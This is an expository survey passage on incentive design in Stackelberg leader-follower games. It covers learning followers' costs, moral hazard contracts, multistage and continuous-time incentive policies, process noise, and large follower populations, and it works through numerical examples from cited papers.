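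The leader assumes that each marginal cost is a polynomial and estimates its unknown coefficients by least squares. In most rounds she sets the charge from her current estimates. She switches to random charges whenever her accumulated information falls below a threshold that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds t. The share of rounds with random charges therefore falls towards zero. With the best threshold, the squared error of her estimates shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Her regret, the sum of the squared differences between her cost and its minimum, grows no faster than √t log t.

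This bound is on the sum of her squared losses, so it implies that the plain sum of her losses grows no faster than about t^(3/4). Her average loss per round still goes to zero, but the guaranteed rate is much slower than the regret bound suggests.

These rates assume that the agents play the equilibrium of the current round, that the equilibrium is unique, and that the leader sees their actions exactly. If random shocks to the agents' costs also affect their actions, ordinary least squares gives biased estimates. In the paper's remedy, the leader offers each random charge three times and combines the responses so that the shocks average out. This preserves the rates if the shocks are bounded and the agents have enough room to move. In simulations with three agents, the error and the regret fell at the predicted rates over ten runs. When the true costs were trigonometric and the leader fitted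 polynomials, the error in her charges levelled off above zero.

The agents in this model never try to mislead the leader, though they would have a reason to. In the scalar example, any line through the plan other than the tangent lets the follower reach a point he likes better, so he gains whether she overestimates or underestimates ρ. At ρ = 1.5, his cost is 28 if she knows ρ and 27.3 if she thinks it is 1. A follower who expects many more rounds may therefore accept a higher cost now to keep her misinformed. Güçlü, Bose and Başar study this problem.

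### Learning when actions have lasting effects

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change a shared state over time. At the start of each season of play, the leader announces charges that are affine in the state and in each agent's action, and the agents respond with an equilibrium sequence of actions. If she knows their costs, she can choose charges that bring about her preferred outcome and add up to exactly zero.

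If the leader does not know the costs, she computes the charges from her latest estimates and adds a random term that shrinks over the seasons. Her observations of the state and the actions are noisy, which biases her estimates. She corrects this bias using the variance of the noise, which she must know. The paper proves that her average regret and her average budget imbalance both go to zero. Regret here is the difference between her cost and its minimum, not squared.

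The guaranteed rates are slow, and they get slower as the number n of state variables grows. If the random term shrinks at the best rate, the bound on average regret falls roughly like H^(−1/(2n+1)) over H seasons, and the bound on the budget imbalance falls like H^(−1/(4n+2)). With two state variables, halving the first bound takes 32 times as many seasons, and halving the second takes about 1,000 times as many. Actual performance may be much better than these bounds.

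In the simulation, a leader subsidises three countries to clean up two bodies of water that they pollute. Her estimates improved steadily, and her average regret and budget imbalance approached zero. Under a rival method without random charges, the estimation error stopped falling at a much higher level, because the charges hardly varied and the countries' responses gave little information. The noise in her observations had a variance of only 0.00001, so the simulation does not test how well the method works with noisy data.

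### When the true cost is not the best belief

A leader may also revise her belief about the follower's cost partway through a game. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) shows that she can then do better with a wrong belief than with the correct one. The leader in that paper announces either a sequence of her own actions or a rule that depends on the state, not a reaction to the follower's action. After updating her belief, she plans the rest of the game again.

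In one example she announces a sequence of five actions and replans after three. Her total cost is 1,493.9 if she knows the follower's cost throughout and 1,390.6 if she wrongly thinks that he cares more about the state and less about his own effort. The wrong belief leads her to announce that she will do little. He believes her and works harder at the start, and later she does more than she announced. The leader with the correct belief gains less this way because she plans as if she would never revise her plan. The result therefore depends on the follower believing each announcement, even though she may change it.

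When the leader uses a rule that depends on the state, her wrong belief about the follower works as a commitment. In the paper's second example, she expects him to do most of the work, so she hardly acts, and he does more to make up for it. Her cost is 299.4, compared with 347.2 under the correct belief.

Despite these cases, the leader still has reason to learn his cost. In 1,000 simulated encounters between two moving vehicles or robots, a wrong belief sometimes gave the lowest cost, but on average the correct belief came closest to the best result and wrong beliefs did much worse. A leader who updated her belief by Bayes' rule also did nearly as well as possible. If the leader can react to v and reach the leader-optimal outcome, no wrong belief can beat the correct one, because no pair of policies gives her a lower cost than that outcome.

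### Paying for results

In the hardest case, which economists call moral hazard, the leader never sees the follower's action, only a noisy outcome that depends on it. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) solves a version in which the follower runs a linear system with Gaussian noise and chooses between two controllers, one of which takes more effort. The leader sees noisy outputs up to a date T and then pays him one of two amounts. He is risk-averse, so a dollar matters less to him the more he receives.

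Let P₁ be the probability that he gets the higher amount if he makes the effort, and P₀ the probability if he does not. Let D be the cost of the extra effort, measured in utility at the date of payment, and let U₁ and U₀ be his utilities from the two amounts. The cheapest contract just compensates him for the effort and leaves him nothing if he shirks:

P₁U₁ + (1 − P₁)U₀ = D

P₀U₁ + (1 − P₀)U₀ = 0.

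The solution is U₁ = (1 − P₀)D/(P₁ − P₀) and U₀ = −P₀D/(P₁ − P₀). U₀ is negative, so it is a fine. If the leader cannot impose fines, she sets U₀ = 0 and U₁ = D/(P₁ − P₀), and the follower keeps a surplus of P₀D/(P₁ − P₀). The difference P₁ − P₀ plays the role that the inspection probability p played in the gain, so the less her evidence distinguishes effort from shirking, the more she has to pay.

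By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the leader's best test is to compare how likely the outputs are under each controller and pay the higher amount when the ratio of these likelihoods exceeds a threshold. Jeong and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the logarithm of this ratio, so they can compute P₁ and P₀ without simulation. The leader then only has to search over the threshold and the date T. Waiting longer gives her better evidence, but she has to pay more because the follower discounts later payments more heavily than she does.

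In one example, a health insurer pays a customer to walk more but sees only her weekly weight. The best contract lasts 80 weeks and pays $217 if she passes a test based on her weight, and nothing otherwise. The published costs imply that she passes with probability 0.66 if she makes the effort and 0.15 if she does not, so the insurer pays $143 on average when she makes the effort. If it could see her effort, it would need to pay only $56 at the same date.

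In the other example, a grid operator pays a generator to control frequency more tightly. The best contract lasts only 1.8 seconds and pays $31.65. The published figures imply that the generator passes with probability 0.986 if it makes the effort and 0.966 if it does not, so the operator pays about $31 for effort it could buy for about one cent if it could observe the effort directly. The contract is so short largely because of an odd assumption that the generator's discount factor is 0.995 per tenth of a second, which halves the value of a payment every 14 seconds.

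The results also depend on the follower having only two controllers to choose from. If he could choose any level of effort, the leader would have to check that he does not prefer an intermediate level. Using only two payments keeps the contract easy to understand but makes it more expensive, because a payment that rose gradually with the evidence would give a risk-averse follower the same incentive with less risk.

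## Several stages and many followers

Most of the games so far ended after one exchange. If the players meet at several dates and their actions change a shared state, the leader can use her later actions to react to the follower's earlier ones. *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984) shows how.

### Reacting one stage late

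One of their examples, with the signs of the actions reversed, describes two players working down a backlog x over four stages. In stage k the leader removes u(k) and the follower removes v(k):

x(k+1) = x(k) − u(k) − v(k).

Each player's loss is the sum of the squared backlogs plus a term for each stage, which is 2u² + v² for the leader and u² + 3v² for the follower. Only the leader can work in the last stage.

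Step 1, the leader-optimal outcome, now runs backwards from the end. Let P(k)x² be her lowest cost from stage k onwards if the follower cooperates. In the last stage she removes a third of the backlog, which gives P(3) = 5/3. For the earlier stages,

P(k) = 1 + 1/(1/P(k+1) + 1/2 + 1).

This is a Riccati equation, which replaces the single linear system of the one-stage game. It gives 1.476, 1.459 and 1.458 for stages 2, 1 and 0. The plan for a backlog of 100 is as follows.

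| Stage | Backlog | Leader removes | Follower removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| 1 | 31.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The leader's cost under the plan is 14,576. If she carried out her part regardless of what the follower did, he would remove only 31.1 in the first stage, and her cost would rise to 15,388.

The leader doesn't see v(0) before she chooses u(0). In stage 1 she knows both backlogs and her own action, so she can work out v(0) = x(0) − x(1) − u(0) and react to it. Başar and Selbuz, Tolwinski, and Papavassilopoulos and Cruz found solutions based on this idea around 1980.

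Let gᵢ and hₖ be the gradients of the follower's total cost with respect to u(i) and v(k), taken at the plan. The leader's reaction in stage i to a departure in an earlier stage k has the gain

Q(i, k) = −gᵢhₖᵀ / (sum of ‖gⱼ‖² over all stages j after k).

This is the one-stage formula with the leader's later actions treated as one long vector. If d(k) is his departure from the plan in stage k, the policy is

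u(1) = u*(1) + 11.34 d(0)

u(2) = u*(2) + 3.66 d(0) + 10.69 d(1)

u(3) = u*(3) + 1.46 d(0) + 4.28 d(1) + 10.00 d(2).

(The paper prints these gains with the wrong sign, and the two on d(1) ten times too small.)

The policy makes the plan the follower's best choice, but its gains are very high because most of the backlog is gone by the time the leader can react, so her actions have little marginal effect on his cost. High gains again make her cost sensitive to his mistakes. If he misses his first target by one unit and then does whatever is best for him, her cost rises by about 520. An error with a standard deviation of 1.25 units in that stage would cancel the entire 812 that the policy saves her.

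Zheng and colleagues keep the one-stage conditions on the follower's cost and on what the leader observes of his actions. They also require that, as long as the follower has a marginal incentive to deviate from the plan, the leader still has a later action that affects his cost to first order.

### The last action

The timing condition explains why the follower does nothing in the last stage of the example. If his action in that stage mattered, the leader would have no later move in which to respond, so he would do what suited him.

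Her loss from this depends on how much is left to decide. Suppose he can also work in stage 3. If that stage were the whole game, her cost after the initial backlog would be 0.476x², compared with 0.4x² if he cooperated. In the four-stage game she loses only 0.7 out of 14,574, because little of the backlog remains by stage 3.

The problem disappears if she sees v(k) before she chooses u(k). Zheng and colleagues work backwards through this version, solving a small reversed game in each stage. In the backlog example, the gains fall to 2.2, 2.3 and 4.8 for stages 0, 1 and 2. A one-unit mistake in the first stage costs her 26 instead of 520. The policy remains optimal if the players restart from any later stage, because it depends only on the current backlog and his current action.

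If the game has no final date, the same gain may work at every stage. *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (2024) uses such a policy, with a constant matrix as the gain. In the backlog example the gain would be 2.21.

### Continuous time

Zheng and colleagues also treat games in which both players act continuously. In one of them the state obeys dx/dt = 2x + u + v, so it grows if nobody acts. The leader's running cost is 6x² + u² + v² and the follower's is qx² + rv². She wants both players to apply −3x, and she can get this with the constant gain

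6r/q − 1.

At q = 6 and r = 1, the follower already weighs the state against his own effort as the leader does, and the gain is zero. At r = 2, the gain is 1.

He also follows the plan if she reacts only to his past departures, weighting his departure from s units of time ago by 8(6r/q − 1)e^(−4s) and adding up the results. A lasting departure then gets twice the response it would under the instant gain, which makes up for the delay.

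With several state variables, a constant gain may not exist, because both gradients are linear in the state and the gain must map one to the other at every state. When no constant gain does this, Zheng and colleagues give a policy that depends on the initial state.

A fixed end date brings back the problem of the last action, because the leader has almost no time to respond near the end. The paper therefore requires that the follower's influence not be much stronger than hers as both approach zero. In its example, his influence on the state fades to zero at the final moment. If it stayed constant, the integral in this condition would be infinite.

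### What process noise changes

The leader could infer the follower's actions from the backlog because nothing else affected it. Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg equilibria for discrete-time dynamic games*, study the case where random shocks also affect the state.

One of their examples is a two-step version of the scalar example at β = 1. The follower first chooses v, which gives x₂ = x₁ − v + w, where w is a mean-zero shock. The leader then chooses u. Her cost is (x₂ − u)² + 2u² + v², and his is (x₂ − u)² + v². A second shock, omitted here, adds a constant to both costs. She wants v = 2x₁/5 and u = x₂/3.

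Without the shock, x₂ equals 3x₁/5 on the plan, so she can write the same action in many ways:

u = x₁/5 + a(x₂ − 3x₁/5), for any number a.

These rules give the same action as long as he follows the plan and differ only in how she reacts if he does not. She can therefore choose the value of a only for its effect on him, and here a = 0 is right. With the shock, x₂ varies even when he complies. Only a = 1/3 gives the best response to the shock, but then she also makes up a third of any work he leaves undone, so he cuts v from 0.4x₁ to 0.31x₁.

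If she sees v as well as x₂, she can separate the two:

u = x₂/3 + (1/3)(v − 2x₁/5).

The second term cancels her reaction to his effort, so she reacts only to the shock. The paper prints 5/14 for his share and 8/27 for the gain, but these values do not solve the game as stated. The table gives her expected cost when x₁ = 10 and the shock has variance 4.

| What the leader does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
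| Sees x₂ only, responds to it as if he would comply (a = 1/3) | 44.1 |
| Ignores x₂ (a = 0) | 44.0 |
| Sees x₂ only, uses the best affine rule | 43.3 |
| Sees x₂ and v | 42.7 |

So a record of the follower's actions has a value of its own in a noisy system.

Shocks also make it valuable to keep observing the state. Suppose a shock of variance σ² hits the backlog after each of the four stages. If nobody observed the backlog after the start, the shocks would add 10σ² to the leader's cost. If both players observe it in every stage and she can hold him to the plan, the shocks add (P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + 1)σ² = 5.6σ².

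### Plans that do not react

In many dynamic games the leader never sees the follower's actions. She announces how her own action will depend on time and on what she observes about the state, and he responds to the whole plan.

In Bagchi and Basar (1981), *Stackelberg Strategies in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, each player gets one noisy reading of the initial state, and neither reading contains the other. When the variables are Gaussian, the leader's best control at time t is affine in her reading. The first term depends only on the mean of the initial state, not on how noisy the readings are. The second is a time-varying gain multiplied by the difference between her reading and its mean. Both terms come from integral equations.

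The scalar example has the same structure. Let β = 1, z₀ = 10 and σ² = 4, let each player have a private reading with noise variance 1, and let the leader commit to a rule based on her reading y. Her best affine rule is

u = 2 + 0.179(y − 10).

If the noise variance of both readings rises to 4, the gain falls to 0.130 and the 2 does not change. With perfect readings, the gain would be 0.2.

Li and colleagues let both players observe the state continuously through noise, with nested information. To describe the solution, they pair the state X with a second vector Y of the same size. Y starts at zero and measures how far the leader is bound by what she led the follower to expect. His control is linear in his estimates of X and Y. Hers combines her own estimates with his. The first gain matrix solves

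dP/dt + AᵀP + PA + PSP + Q = 0,

backwards from the final date, where A, S and Q come from the dynamics and both players' costs. The second gain matrix is harder to find. Its equation contains the error covariance of the follower's estimate, and the equation for that covariance contains the second gain matrix. One runs backwards from the end and the other forwards from the start, so they have to be solved together.

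In the one-stage game with nested information, the leader could compute her estimate first and put it into the policy. Here she can't separate estimation from control in this way.

If the leader's action depends on the current state, the follower takes into account how his influence on the state will change her action, so the slope of her rule enters his optimality condition. Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012), in *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, derive the Riccati equations for this case but leave open whether a solution exists. They prove that a solution exists, under suitable assumptions, when her plan does not depend on the state.

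### Why the leader may want to change her plan

In the scalar example with β = 0.5 and θ = 7, suppose the leader announces a plain action that she will carry out after the follower acts. Her best announcement is u = 1.11. He responds with 2.95, and her cost is 15.5. Once he has acted, though, she can lower her cost to 15.3 by playing 1.35 instead. If he expects her to revise, he plays only 2.15, and her cost is 18.0.

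The leader made her announcement to close part of the gap and to influence the follower. After he has acted, only the first purpose remains. The same thing happens over many stages, which is why Bensoussan and colleagues call such plans time-inconsistent. In the equations of Li and colleagues, a leader who replanned halfway through would reset Y to zero and so drop her earlier commitments.

One remedy is a policy that is optimal from every date onwards. Bensoussan and colleagues describe this "feedback" solution, in which the leader has an advantage over the follower only at each instant. The solution is time-consistent, but the leader gives up the influence she would have with a binding plan.

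A leader who can react to v and reach her leader-optimal outcome has a milder problem because, as in the one-stage game, she wants to revise her policy only after the follower departs from the action she intended. In the backlog example, if he fell one unit short in the first stage, the policy with a one-stage delay would require her to add 4.1 units to the backlog in the next stage, and he might reasonably doubt that she would do it.

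### When the leader pays for the incentive

In the policies above, the leader's reaction is an action with a physical effect. Matt and colleagues study a leader who has no action of her own and can only pay. The state x should be close to a target x̂, and it moves according to

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bv(k).

She pays the follower m(x̂ − x) for each unit of v and keeps the factor m fixed for the whole period. He bears a cost of Rv² and considers only the current stage, so he plays v = m(x̂ − x)/(2R). Her cost in each stage is Q(x̂ − x)² plus the payment, which comes to

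(Q + m²/(2R)) (x̂ − x)².

The part of x̂ − x that is not permanent shrinks by the same factor, A − Bm/(2R), in every stage. Her total cost is therefore a sum of geometric series, and Matt and colleagues write it out in closed form. The best m generally has no such formula, but it does in some limiting cases. If the state tends to drift away from the target (A is between −1 and 1 and x̂ is not zero), the best factor over a very long period is

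m = QB/(1 − A).

The price does not depend on R, so the leader can set it without knowing how much the follower minds effort. If he minds it more, raising the price gets less effort from him but also costs her less, and the two effects cancel. The formula for the price fails if he minds effort so little that he overshoots the target by more each time.

If A = 1, the state stays where he leaves it, so she pays only until it reaches the target. The best factor is then √(B²Q²/4 + 2QR) − BQ/2, which does depend on R.

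The paper's numerical example has A = 0.4, B = Q = R = 1 and x̂ = 1. The state starts at zero on average, with variance 0.1, and the period has ten stages. The paper shows the optimum in graphs, and its formula gives these values:

| Factor m | Leader's cost over ten stages |
|---|---|
| 0 (no payments) | 10.12 |
| 1.05 (the best) | 5.60 |
| 1.67 (the long-run formula) | 6.29 |

Ten stages are too few for the long-run formula to apply, because the state starts far from the target, where a high price is expensive. In the long run, a factor of 1.67 costs her 0.419 per stage, compared with 0.265 if she could dictate v and only had to cover his cost of effort. He keeps half of every payment as profit, so she buys less effort than would be efficient.

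With several state variables, the leader's cost may have more than one local minimum. Matt and colleagues derive the gradient of this cost so that a computer can search for a local minimum. In their two-variable example, the search converges to a factor that brings the state to the target.

The results depend on the follower being short-sighted. The price falls as the state approaches the target, so a follower who planned ahead would have a reason to hold back and keep the price high. Matt and colleagues leave this case for later work.

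### Several followers

Suppose N customers cut their use at the same time. Given the leader's policy, they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, so following the plan must be each customer's best choice when the others follow it. How hard this is for the leader to achieve depends on what she observes.

If the leader sees each follower's action, she can give each follower his own gain. A follower with k actions then adds k equations, and a leader with n actions gains nk new coefficients to solve them with. If she sees only the total of their actions, one gain has to satisfy every follower's equations, so each new follower adds equations but no coefficients. In general she then needs at least as many actions as there are followers.

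For example, suppose two customers and the company share a gap of θ − u − v₁ − v₂. The first customer's cost is the squared gap plus v₁², the second's is the squared gap plus 1.5v₂², and the company's is the squared gap plus 2u² + 0.5(v₁² + v₂²). The company wants the customers to make equal cuts, and it can achieve this by responding to their cuts with gains of 1 and 2. If its meter shows only the total, the first customer cuts 1.5 times as much as the second under any affine policy. Identical customers would need the same gain, so metering only the total would not cause this problem.

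### Very large populations

Even with identical followers, the gain can run out of control as their number grows. Suppose that the gap depends on the average cut v̄, so that each customer's cost is (θ − u − v̄)² + vᵢ². The leader weighs the average of vᵢ² by β and reacts to v̄. One more unit from a single customer moves the average by only 1/N, so the gain that makes the plan his best choice is

Q = N/β − 1.

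At β = 0.5 this is 1 for a single customer and 199 for a hundred. If each customer misses his target by an independent error with standard deviation s, the errors add 6.5s² to the leader's expected cost when N = 1 and about 1,190s² when N = 100. With infinitely many customers, no finite gain works.

Sanjari, Bose and Başar (2025), in *Incentive designs for Stackelberg games with a large number of followers*, prove more generally that with finitely many symmetric followers, the leader has a policy that treats them all alike and reaches the leader-optimal outcome. But they also give a quadratic Gaussian game with infinitely many followers in which no smooth policy of finite size reaches that outcome.

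Their solution is to give incentives to one major follower, whose influence does not shrink as the number of other followers grows. The leader generally does worse than if she could influence everyone, but her policies can converge to a limit, and under suitable conditions that limit is nearly optimal when the population is large but finite. In the example above, the small customers would do almost nothing, and she would have to rely on the large one.

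In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Yardim and colleagues (2025) study a related approximation that replaces N interchangeable agents with an infinite population. They bound the resulting error in the designer's objective by a term that shrinks like 1/√N. They assume that small changes in the agents' behaviour cause only proportionally small changes in rewards and dynamics, which fails if the gain grows with N.

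The gain need not grow if the leader has a separate control for each follower. In Xiang and Shi (2026), *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty*, the leader's control for each follower enters his own dynamics and cost, so her whole reaction to his behaviour affects him.

Their leader also does not fully know how her own state evolves. She treats the error in her model as an opponent who pushes the state in the worst direction and pays γ² for each unit of squared push. The smaller γ is, the more caution she asks of her plan. A Riccati equation determines whether the opponent's problem has a finite answer. In the simplest case, her cost is x² over a period of length T, and x moves only when someone pushes it. The solution is then

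K(t) = γ tan((T − t)/γ),

which stays finite over the whole period only if γ is above 2T/π. For T = 10 the threshold is about 6.4. Below it, the opponent can drive her cost up without limit.

Xiang and Shi solve the game for an infinite population and then use the resulting controls for a finite number N of followers. They prove that, as N grows, the leader's cost approaches the best she could get against the worst disturbance, and a single follower's possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero. Their definition of success requires only the followers' average control to match the leader's plan, so an individual follower's control can differ from it.
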